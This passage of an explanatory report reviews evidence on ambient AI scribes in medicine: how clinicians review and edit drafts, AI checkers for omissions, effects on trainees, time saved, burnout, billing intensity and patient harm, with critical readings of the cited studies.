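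*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with clinicians' final text in 62,811 sections of notes from two vendors' products. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542, an average of about 3.4 deletions and 2.6 insertions per section. Some insertions must restore things the AI scribe left out, but others could be the doctor's unspoken reasoning or standard text she adds to every note, and the counts don't separate them.

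Researchers have begun to sort edits by purpose. *Actionable Feedback* (November 2026) divides clinicians' changes to the assessment and plan into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that serves a single intention. This could distinguish a corrected dose from a preferred phrase. However, the method covers only what clinicians changed, so the data do not include errors they missed.

Few studies measure how long review takes. O'Kane and colleagues report that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, which would add up to an hour and a half for 20 patients. In Hawaii, frequent users spent 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes, including any writing they did themselves. If reading a 1,000-word note takes about four minutes, either the doctors had little time left for corrections or they didn't read every word.

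Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. This result may not apply to scribes, because a reply is usually much shorter than a clinical note and drafting it saves less writing.

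### Are signed notes accurate?

Studies of clinicians' edits include tens of thousands of finished sections, so Anderson's 2026 statement that no research had examined the edited note that reaches the chart is no longer literally true. But these studies compare the finished text with the draft, not with what people said in the visit, so they would miss a wrong drug listed in both versions.

Little is known about whether signed notes are accurate. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that human review works only if the reviewer is good at it and actually does it. They write that the published evidence on scribes addresses neither condition, and that no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate or whether trainees catch the errors in drafts.

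*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, by Biro, Pines and colleagues (*JMIR Medical Informatics*, August 2026), states that clinicians face automation complacency and lack the time and training to act as fact-checkers. It is an opinion article with no new data, and two of its five authors work at Suki, a scribe vendor. The four sources it cites for this point date from 1993 to 2012, before AI scribes existed. They support the general idea that people rely too much on automation, but they can't show how often doctors miss errors in an AI scribe's draft.

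Biro and colleagues explain that screen design can affect how well doctors review drafts, even when two products' drafts are equally accurate. For example, one product may present the note as a dense block of text. The electronic health record also limits what a vendor can display, so the same scribe may be easier to check in one hospital than in another. Few vendors provide evidence of how clinicians find errors on their screens.

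They also point out that there are no established standards for audit trails showing how a note was produced. To measure the accuracy of signed notes, researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed version from the same visit. Independent clinicians could then count the errors in the draft, see which ones the doctor corrected and find any that she added.

### Help for the reviewer

Training, which Elsayed also recommends, is the remedy clinics can introduce most quickly. Tim Cooper, a GP, argues for it more forcefully in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), which states that the missing safeguard "isn't regulation – it's training clinicians to read the output critically".

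Cooper is also a clinical director at Heidi, which sells an AI scribe, and the article is a sponsored feature. He declares this interest, and he welcomes UK proposals to monitor medical AI more closely after its release. Still, his emphasis on training suits a vendor, because it leaves clinics to catch errors, whereas a rule on error rates would make companies like his responsible for preventing them. He is right that few clinicians have learned to review AI drafts, but that is no reason to choose training over regulation. In the formula, training can raise only the share of errors caught, and the vendor largely determines how many errors the draft contains.

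It is also uncertain how far training would raise that share. Raka and colleagues favour training but list this among the questions researchers still have to test. The radiologists' results give some reason for caution, since years of experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

A scribe can also link each sentence in the note to the part of the transcript it came from. If the doctor clicks on "lungs clear" and finds no matching words, she has found a hallucination in seconds. Unless she can also play the audio, links are less useful when speech recognition made the mistake, because an incorrect "Risperdal" in the note would lead to the same word in the transcript. Links also don't reveal omissions, because information missing from the note has no sentence to click on.

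Links to the transcript work only while the transcript exists, and in Hawaii, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. The links may also be lost when the doctor copies and pastes the note into the electronic health record, as most products required in one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite.

Error reporting helps future patients more than the current one. It also has to be very easy. Taylor and colleagues' survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most of their volunteers completed it fewer times than requested, despite repeated reminders. Ordinary users would probably report even less often. A low number of reports could mean that the scribe is accurate or that doctors have stopped looking for errors. To tell the difference, Taylor and colleagues suggest also tracking how many notes doctors leave unedited and how many they edit heavily. A sudden rise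 in unedited notes would be a reason to check a sample.

### A second AI as checker

Another AI model can check the draft against the transcript and warn the doctor about mistakes. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works with 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They first asked a model in eight simple ways to judge each note. When the error was a false statement, the model rated the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

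According to the researchers, a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine. Results improved when the model first listed the important facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version, which uses a single request to the model, caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes, and cost about five cents a note.

A version with several steps caught fewer, 24.6%, but wrongly flagged only 2.7%. It cost 45 cents when there was one note per visit. It also identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so the doctor wouldn't have to search the whole note.

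Neither version worked well when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The cheaper version caught 7% of these cases and the more expensive one caught none. The cheaper version also needed new settings to work on real scribes' notes. With the original settings, it would have flagged about 44% of the notes in which the team's census had found no error, and doctors would soon have learned to ignore it.

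Fox and his co-authors use this kind of checker in their own production work. They included it in the test and reported that it was little better than guessing at detecting omissions, which makes their negative findings more credible.

A checker could still help a doctor who misses most omissions. If she catches 30% of them and the checker catches 37% of the rest, 44 of every 100 omissions remain instead of 70. But she might be less careful when the checker gives no warning. If she then catches only 10% herself, 57 remain, which is still fewer than 70, but she would probably also miss more false statements.

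Doctors could try the same method without software by writing down the three or four most important facts from the visit before opening the draft, then looking for each one in the note. Testing this on notes with facts deliberately removed would show whether it is worth the extra half minute.

### Trainees who edit before they can write

Residents have good reason to use an AI scribe, since Raka and colleagues cite a large study in which residents saved several times as much time as the average user. But writing notes is also part of how doctors learn to reason. To explain in four lines why a patient is breathless, a trainee must decide which findings matter and how they are connected. If a scribe writes those lines, the trainee can approve them without making those decisions.

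Raka and colleagues support this worry with the generation effect, a finding from psychology that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. They distinguish doctors who lose a skill (deskilling) from trainees who never acquire it (never-skilling) and trainees who adopt the AI's mistakes as their own (mis-skilling). In one pilot, 48 internal medicine residents wrote nearly 1,000 notes with a scribe, and the organisers warned that trainees could become "passive editors".

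The evidence of harm is thin, because nobody has followed trainees who use scribes and measured their reasoning over time. Writing notes by hand doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since a resident who copies yesterday's note and changes the date gets little practice at it.

In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked at public materials from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two had active pilots, but none of the courses they found covered AI scribes. Their framework, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. It sets out four skills to teach through simulated visits.

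| Skill | Exercise | How teachers would assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Correct a draft that contains planted omissions, hallucinations and wrong statements | Share of errors found, for each type |
| Judging what matters | Correct a draft whose facts are right but whose emphasis or order is misleading, and explain the changes | Quality of the explanation and agreement with a model note |
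| Writing without AI | Write a complete note alone at regular intervals | Ratings by teachers over several years |
| Knowing when to trust a draft | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts from easy and difficult visits | Agreement with experts, and the trainee's confidence compared with the errors actually found |

The last exercise addresses complacency most directly. A trainee who feels sure she found every error, then learns she missed four of the six, has a reason to read the next draft more carefully.

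Raka and colleagues want students to learn to write notes on their own before editing a scribe's drafts, but they don't say when a student is ready. A school that waits too long will send graduates into hospitals where everyone uses a scribe, without having taught them to check its drafts. The researchers propose comparing trainees who take the course with trainees who don't, on notes with planted errors and on notes written with the scribe switched off.

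## Time saved and effects on burnout

An AI scribe saves time only if checking and correcting its draft takes less time than writing the note. Researchers can measure this by asking clinicians or by using electronic health record logs, which show how long a clinician worked in a note, the inbox or another part of the record. The two methods can give very different results.

Before the Hawaii pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week in the health record outside clinic hours. Only 6 said so when using the scribe. Harvey and colleagues also had logs for the 45 frequent users, whose time in notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, from about 66 to 53. Their after-hours time in the record, or "pajama time", fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance.

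Part of the difference comes from how Epic, the company that makes the record system, defines pajama time. On weekdays, it counts only work done before 7 am or after 5:30 pm. A doctor whose clinic closes at 4 pm and who writes notes until 5:30 pm has worked outside clinic hours but has no pajama time. People also estimate their own hours poorly, and these clinicians had volunteered for the pilot and put their names on the surveys.

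Logs from the health record can also overstate the time saved. Some products let clinicians edit the draft on the vendor's website before it enters the record, and the logs may not capture that editing time.

Doctors' own accounts of the time saved vary widely. A doctor named Wilson told Crouch (2025) that her scribe saved her more than an hour a day. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day and another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

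Note times can fall without a scribe, so a comparison group is necessary even when the logs are accurate. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7. Subtracting the non-users' improvement reduces the users' saving from 30 seconds per visit to about 12.

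### Two randomised trials

*NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of scribes in its December 2025 issue. Random assignment matters because clinicians who choose a scribe may differ from those who don't, such as by being further behind on their notes.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that began in November 2024. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to their usual way of writing notes. Compared with the control group, Nabla users reduced their time per note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users reduced theirs by 1.7%, but the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the trial doesn't show whether DAX saved any time. It also doesn't show that Nabla is faster than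 DAX, because the two products' intervals overlap so much.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group's time fell by 18 seconds, so Nabla's effect was about 23 seconds per note.

This average includes many visits without a scribe, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the visits in which physicians used it, they saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits.

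Both groups with scribes also scored better on burnout. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, DAX users gained 2.8 points over the control group and Nabla users 2.7. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

The researchers recorded one adverse event in two months, and it was mild. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The low number of adverse events is only modest reassurance, since physicians can't report errors they overlook.

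The other trial tested the Abridge scribe with 66 clinicians, mostly physicians, in two states at the University of Wisconsin's health system. In this stepped-wedge design, three groups started using the scribe six weeks apart in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Over the 24 weeks, the clinicians wrote 38% of their 71,487 notes with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

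The trial had two main outcomes, both measured on five-point scales. A burnout score, which combined exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), but this gain wasn't statistically significant. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) gives a P value of 0.04 for fulfilment, and the researchers had set a stricter threshold of P < 0.025 for each outcome because they were testing two.

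Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 10 to 33). Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result was sensitive to extreme values. In a talk about the trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain that these values came from scaling everyone's logs to a standard eight-hour day. For example, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and then writes for two appears to write for 16. When the team removed the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant. The reduction in note time held up in a similar check.

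None of the trial's 12 main and secondary outcomes measured harm to patients. The team used an AI model to rate 7,966 notes against their transcripts, and the average score was 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The thoroughness score warrants some caution because the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at noticing omissions.

### Thirteen minutes or sixteen

The largest comparison is observational. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in *JAMA*, analysed logs from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Of these, 1,809 received access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

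effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

Documentation time per eight hours of scheduled patient care fell by about 7 minutes among adopters and rose by about 7 minutes among non-adopters. The researchers then adjusted the comparison for stable differences between clinicians, month-to-month changes and the number of visits.

In the study, adopters saved 16.0 minutes of documentation time (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 minutes of total time in the record (9.1 to 17.7) per eight scheduled patient hours. Accounts of the study differ on which figure is the saving in documentation time. Documentation is part of the total, so the figures imply that adopters spent two or three more minutes on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the saved time went to messages, test results or checking notes for accuracy.

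Adopters initially spent 2.68 hours on documentation, so the 16 minutes saved is a 10.0% reduction. The paper also gives 11.7% in its discussion, but 10.0% matches its baseline. Time spent in the record outside working hours didn't change significantly.

Time savings varied widely around the average. Adopters saved 27 minutes of documentation in primary care and 7 minutes in surgical specialties. Residents saved 94 minutes, a quarter of their documentation time, but only 37 of them had a scribe.

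Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rotenstein argues that health systems should help clinicians become comfortable enough to use the tools often. That may work, but clinicians could also be using the scribe more because it suits their patients and saves them time. The paper reports that 32% of adopters were frequent users, but it counts 452 clinicians whose use was unknown as infrequent users. Among those with known use, the share is 43%.

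At four of the five systems, clinicians chose to adopt the scribe. The method accounts for fixed differences between them and their colleagues, but not for changes that happened around the time they signed up. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption, so they provide little evidence about clinicians who have used a scribe for years.

### The fall in burnout after 30 days

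Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure burnout. For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days of using Abridge. In a widely quoted result, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7).

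That result comes from 186 clinicians, because one health system hadn't asked about burnout and some answers were missing. The survey measured burnout with one question on a five-point scale and counted a score of 3 or more as burnout. A score of 3 means a clinician is beginning to burn out and has at least one symptom. Severe burnout, a score of 4 or more, fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

The study had no control group of clinicians who went through the same month without the scribe, so it can't show how many participants would have felt better anyway. People often volunteer for help when things are at their worst, and many improve within a month even without it, an effect called regression to the mean. A quieter month in the clinic or the attention that comes with a pilot could also lower the score.

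Of 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. If clinicians who disliked the scribe were less likely to complete the second one, the results would look too good.

The survey may have encouraged favourable answers. It wasn't anonymous, the vendor distributed it at five of the six systems, and the second round introduced its questions with the words "With Abridge". Some authors were Abridge employees, though two independent researchers did the analysis and had registered their plan in advance.

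Results from other surveys of the same kind vary. JUCM reports that burnout at Mass General Brigham fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days. In Hawaii, it fell from 59.5% to 50.6%. That fall wasn't statistically significant, but the group of 79 was too small to rule out one as large as Olson and colleagues found.

The Wisconsin trial is better evidence of a benefit because it compared clinicians who had a scribe with colleagues still waiting for one. The share with high work exhaustion in that trial fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. However, clinicians in both randomised trials knew whether they had a scribe, and those pleased to have one may have answered questions about their work more favourably in general. Scribes probably reduce burnout in the first months, but the size of the reduction is still uncertain.

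### The 80% claim

In "The Pitt", Dr Al-Hashimi promises 80% less charting. The table compares that promise with the measured savings, converted into shares of an eight-hour day. For UCLA, the conversion assumes 20 visits a day. The last row applies her 80% to the 2.68 hours of documentation that Rotenstein and colleagues recorded.

| Clinicians | Minutes saved a day | Share of eight hours | Source |
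|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA physicians assigned to Nabla | 8 | 1.6% | Lukac and colleagues |
| Olson's survey group, own estimate of after-hours work | 11 | 2.3% | Olson and colleagues |
| Frequent users in Hawaii, no control group | 14 | 2.8% | Harvey and colleagues |
| All adopters at five health systems | 16 | 3.3% | Rotenstein and colleagues |
| Wisconsin trial | 22 | 4.5% | Consultant360 |
| Primary care adopters at five health systems | 27 | 5.6% | Rotenstein and colleagues |
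| If the 80% claim were true | 129 | 27% | Calculated from Rotenstein and colleagues |

Her figure is about eight times the average saving in the *JAMA* study. Many clinicians finish their notes after the eight scheduled hours, so the savings are an even smaller share of their total working time.

Some studies report savings close to 80%, but under artificial conditions. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter, a reduction of 69.1%. In a simulation, every visit in the scribe group uses the scribe, whereas physicians at UCLA left it off in about two visits out of three.

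Evidence from emergency departments is mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes one department where documentation during the shift took 2 minutes 45 seconds per patient with an AI scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without, a reduction of 28%. Doctors used the scribe in only 11.2% of eligible encounters, mostly with less seriously ill patients, whose notes are probably quicker to write. In another department, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Replacing human scribes with software may therefore increase the time doctors spend on notes.

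### Attention and mental effort

Babula, a doctor who had used a scribe for a year, told Gulf Today (2025) that he spends as much time as before. The logs would therefore show no benefit for him, but he said he has "a much higher-quality note" and can face his patients and listen to the whole conversation.

Other clinicians describe the same change. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, clinicians rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 8.6 out of 10, up from 6.5. Clinicians' ratings also rose in Hawaii, but their patients' answers barely changed. Among patients of frequent users, the share who said their clinician had definitely listened carefully rose from 92.6% to 93.2%, which could be chance. So many patients already gave the best answer that the question couldn't have detected much improvement.

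Researchers in Wisconsin interviewed 20 patients, who found their clinicians more present and the clinicians' explanations clearer. The researchers had invited 856 people, so the 20 who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Clinicians also find notes less tiring to write with a scribe. In Hawaii, they rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.3 out of 20 before the pilot and 6.6 with the scribe. Correcting a draft may take less effort than reconstructing a conversation from memory, even when it takes almost as long.

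Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the modest time savings are unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout. The UCLA trial supports her view, since DAX users saved no measurable time but their burnout scores improved as much as those of Nabla users. However, the same pattern would appear if physicians were just pleased with a new tool, and a two-month trial is too short to tell whether that feeling lasts.

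### How much review the savings would cover

The logs already include the time clinicians now spend editing in the record, so the 16 minutes saved in the *JAMA* study is net of their current level of review. Spread over 20 visits, that is 48 seconds per visit, enough time for a doctor to read about 190 words, or roughly a fifth of an average note in the Hawaii pilot.

If a doctor uses the scribe in only half of her visits, the average time saved comes to 96 seconds per AI draft. That is about enough for Elsayed's minimum check, if she isn't already doing one. If she now only skims the drafts, reading each one in full would take longer than the average time saved.

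An AI scribe might still be worth having even if a doctor spends all the time it saves on checking its notes. She would go home no earlier, but she could look at her patients during the visit and find the notes less tiring to produce.

A doctor can't use the saved time for review if her employer has already filled it with appointments. Adopters in the *JAMA* study had about half a visit more per week, although none of the five health systems required them to book extra patients in return for a scribe. A hospital that relies on more visits to pay for the software is using time that its doctors may need for review.

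Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks people have overstated the time savings. He also worries about what happens at the 50th note, according to Medical Economics' *The AI scribe era is here, with Robert Wachter, M.D., and more* (2026). The logs would record a time saving if a doctor was only glancing at drafts by then, just as they would if the drafts had improved.

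## After signing, in later care and billing

A doctor reviewing a draft can still remember the visit. Once she signs the note, it goes to people who weren't there, including the next clinician, the billing office, the insurer and sometimes a lawyer. Some scribes also write patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, so their text can reach people outside the clinic. Shryock (2026) writes in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read AI-written notes closely.

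### How one wrong diagnosis spreads

In the University of California, Davis pilot, one draft note wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes, and the physician reported the error. If she had missed it and signed the note, she could have added diabetes to the patient's problem list, and the billing office could have put the diabetes code on the insurance claim.

In June the patient comes back with a sore shoulder. Some scribes draw on earlier notes and existing diagnoses as well as the conversation. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) examines one of them, Abridge, at a large American health network. A scribe like this can include diabetes in the June draft even if nobody mentioned it, and the doctor has little reason to object, because the entry agrees with the record. If she refers the patient to a surgeon, the letter repeats it. The surgeon then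 has three documents that seem to confirm each other but all come from one mistake.

Doctors spread errors by copying old notes long before AI scribes existed, but with a scribe like this one, an error can spread without anyone choosing to copy it.

Physicians at this network also left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged in the notes they kept, and the share rose as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues think the physicians were learning to work with the tool. Automation complacency would produce the same trend, and the researchers did not compare the notes with the recordings to determine which explanation was right.

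To correct the record, someone first has to establish that it is wrong. A blood test can usually show whether a patient has diabetes. A false penicillin allergy is harder to remove because the patient may not remember ever taking the drug, so she may need allergy testing. Until she is tested, her doctors will probably prescribe a different drug. The March recording would show that nobody had mentioned diabetes, but this network keeps audio and transcripts for only 30 days.

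Someone then has to correct every copy by adding a correction to both signed notes, removing the diagnosis from the problem list, writing to the surgeon and amending the claim. If the doctor corrects only the March note, the next draft can pick up the diagnosis from the June note.

An American patient who finds the error can request an amendment under HIPAA. The clinic normally has 60 days to act and can refuse if it believes the record is accurate. If it refuses, she can add a statement of disagreement to the record.

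### More symptoms recorded, less treatment

A scribe might affect care even when its notes contain no errors. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro and colleagues (2026) examined 20,302 notes from annual primary care visits in the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's systems, dated February 2023 to February 2025. *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study online in January 2026 and in its March issue.

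The researchers compared visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits from the same period with no scribe, and visits from before the scribes were introduced. They matched visits one to one across these groups on patients' social, demographic and clinical features. They then used GPT-4o to estimate from the notes the level of psychiatric symptoms in six domains, such as negative emotion and cognition.

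Notes written with an AI scribe had higher estimated symptom levels in all six domains than notes in the other groups. But doctors using a scribe were less likely to respond with a mental health referral, a new psychiatric diagnosis or an antidepressant. The adjusted odds ratio for any of these steps was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95) compared with unscribed visits from the same period. If 20 of every 100 unscribed visits led to one of these steps, about 17 of every 100 visits with an AI scribe would.

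For human scribes, the odds ratio was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11), which is compatible with no difference. The two intervals overlap, so these figures don't show that AI and human scribes have different effects.

Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* quotes the researchers' suggestion that automating notes may make clinicians less active in general, much as pilots became less proficient after autopilot arrived. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not measure clinicians' attention.

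The study can't prove that the scribes caused the difference, because nobody assigned them at random. Doctors who use a scribe may already have been less inclined to prescribe antidepressants, and matching patients doesn't remove differences between doctors. GPT-4o also rated the notes rather than the patients. A scribe that writes down every passing remark about poor sleep will make the same patient look more troubled than a doctor's two-line summary would.

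It is also unclear whether less treatment was worse for these patients. Only 5% of them had at least moderate depressive symptoms on a standard questionnaire, so some of the missing prescriptions might have been unnecessary. Castro and colleagues did not follow the patients afterwards.

### How a fuller note raises the bill

American clinics bill most office visits at one of five levels. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Health systems measure this work in relative value units, which often determine part of a physician's pay. According to Aslim and colleagues, a short, simple visit at level 3 is worth 1.30 units and a long, complex one at level 5 is worth 2.80.

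Suppose a patient comes in about her knee, and the doctor also adjusts her blood pressure drug and reviews her asthma. The doctor is in a hurry and writes only about the knee, so the clinic bills level 3. An AI scribe would record all three problems, which could support level 4. That bill is correct if the doctor dealt with all three. If the patient only mentioned her asthma in passing and the draft listed it as a problem the doctor had assessed, the clinic may be overcharging, but the insurer would receive the same claim.

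Bobby DuPre, a medical informatics executive at the health system FMOL Health, told the Advisory Board (2026) that burned-out clinicians often document the bare minimum for a level 3 visit. He added that scribes suggest billing codes doctors might have left out, and that spending less time on notes can let doctors see more patients.

Other payment systems reward detailed records in different ways. Hospitals receive more for an admission with recorded complications. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run Medicare plans, the government pays a plan more for members with more recorded illnesses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that the extra money goes first to the insurer and reaches doctors only if their contract gives them a share.

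*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect on revenue. It used data from 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare changes among physicians who adopted a scribe with changes among those who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. UCSF reports this as a 5.8% increase, alongside a 2.8% rise in visits, so roughly half of the gain came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit.

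Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect among 1,868 physicians who gained access to Abridge at different times. They report a rise of about 20% in units per physician per month, but their figures, 35 extra units on a base of 226.8, work out to about 15%.

Their explanation for the rise is also incomplete. Physicians had five or six more visits a month and about three more at levels 4 and 5. Even if all six extra visits had been worth 2.80 units each, and three existing visits had moved up from 1.30 to 2.80, the gain would be about 21 units. The other 14 units of the rise would have to come from something else, such as procedures. The paper is a July 2026 draft, and the researchers plan a fuller analysis of the health records.

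Health systems and vendors tend to report higher figures than the San Francisco result. In *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, Bruce (2026) reports that one system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. That figure comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology.

### Under-recorded work or inflated bills

Aslim and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that the more complex visits reflect care that doctors actually delivered. In their results section, they say only that the shift "need not indicate upcoding" (billing for more than the care justified). They did not audit charts, so their evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

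Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra units reflect more services, accurate coding or upcoding. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims, which is mildly reassuring, but an insurer can pay a claim without comparing it with what happened in the visit.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* favours the view that doctors used to record too little. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the analysis had no comparison group, much of the period came before scribes were common, and the billing rules changed partway through. So it can't show that scribes caused the rise, let alone that the new codes were accurate.

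Bills could become inflated without anyone intending it, even if, as Trilliant Health argues, fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy across unrelated organisations. If a widely used scribe recorded every condition a patient mentioned as if the doctor had assessed it, billing codes would rise wherever clinicians signed those notes.

The strongest evidence for inflated coding concerns hospital births. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) used claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers to study anaemia caused by blood loss after delivery. In the hospitals where this diagnosis increased most, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

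The researchers chose this group because its anaemia coding had grown, so the steep rise was guaranteed. The nearly flat transfusion rate is more informative, but many anaemic patients need only iron, not a transfusion. These hospitals had started well below the others, which recorded the diagnosis in 7.9% of admissions, so part of the rise could be catching up.

Stronger evidence comes from an audit at one hospital system, where an insurer's own obstetrician reviewed maternity cases and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The system was one of the most extreme in the country and the insurer had money at stake, so the result can't be generalized to all hospitals. It also isn't evidence about AI scribes specifically. Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and did not know which notes a scribe had drafted, and software that searches records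 for billable diagnoses spread during the same years.

The two national totals have the same weakness, and neither measures what scribes cost. BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies, estimated in March 2026 that about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. In September, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reported a newer Blue Cross estimate of $942 million through 2025.

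The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls the allegations of upcoding unsubstantiated and objects that some insurers automatically cut payments without reading the medical record. Dai and colleagues give the example of Cigna, which in October 2025 began paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Billing companies blame the payment system rather than AI, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

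Spending rises under both explanations. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), based on a workshop with health systems, insurers and technology companies, concludes that more intensive coding would raise costs even if every code were accurate. Across-the-board payment cuts could then penalise doctors who don't use a scribe and whose bills never went up.

Auditing recordings against signed notes and claims could separate the two explanations, at least for the visits audited. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the note. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, although Trilliant Health assumes the evidence for such checks already exists. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are studying Medicare claims to see how much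 of any change in spending comes from extra visits and how much from more intensive coding.

On present evidence, scribes probably raise billing. The San Francisco study suggests an increase of a few percent per visit, some of it for work that doctors used to leave out of their notes. Nobody has shown how large the unjustified part is.

### Harm to patients

The confirmed injuries that Topaz and colleagues described, an unnecessary procedure and surgery on the wrong site, followed errors in older dictation software. The AI scribe trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, recorded one adverse event, which was mild. With 238 physicians and two months of use, the trial was too small and too short to rule out rare, serious harm.

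The draft that told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin and the false diabetes diagnosis were both near misses, because physicians caught them during review. These cases show that AI scribes make dangerous mistakes and that doctors catch some of them.

Most of the figures that appear to measure harm, including those from the California pilot and Anderson's test, are reviewers' judgements of the harm that errors in drafts could cause. They don't measure how many errors would have remained after signing or how many would have changed a patient's treatment.

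GAO writes that inaccuracies "may result in patient harm". Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, says mistakes that are hard to detect could lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

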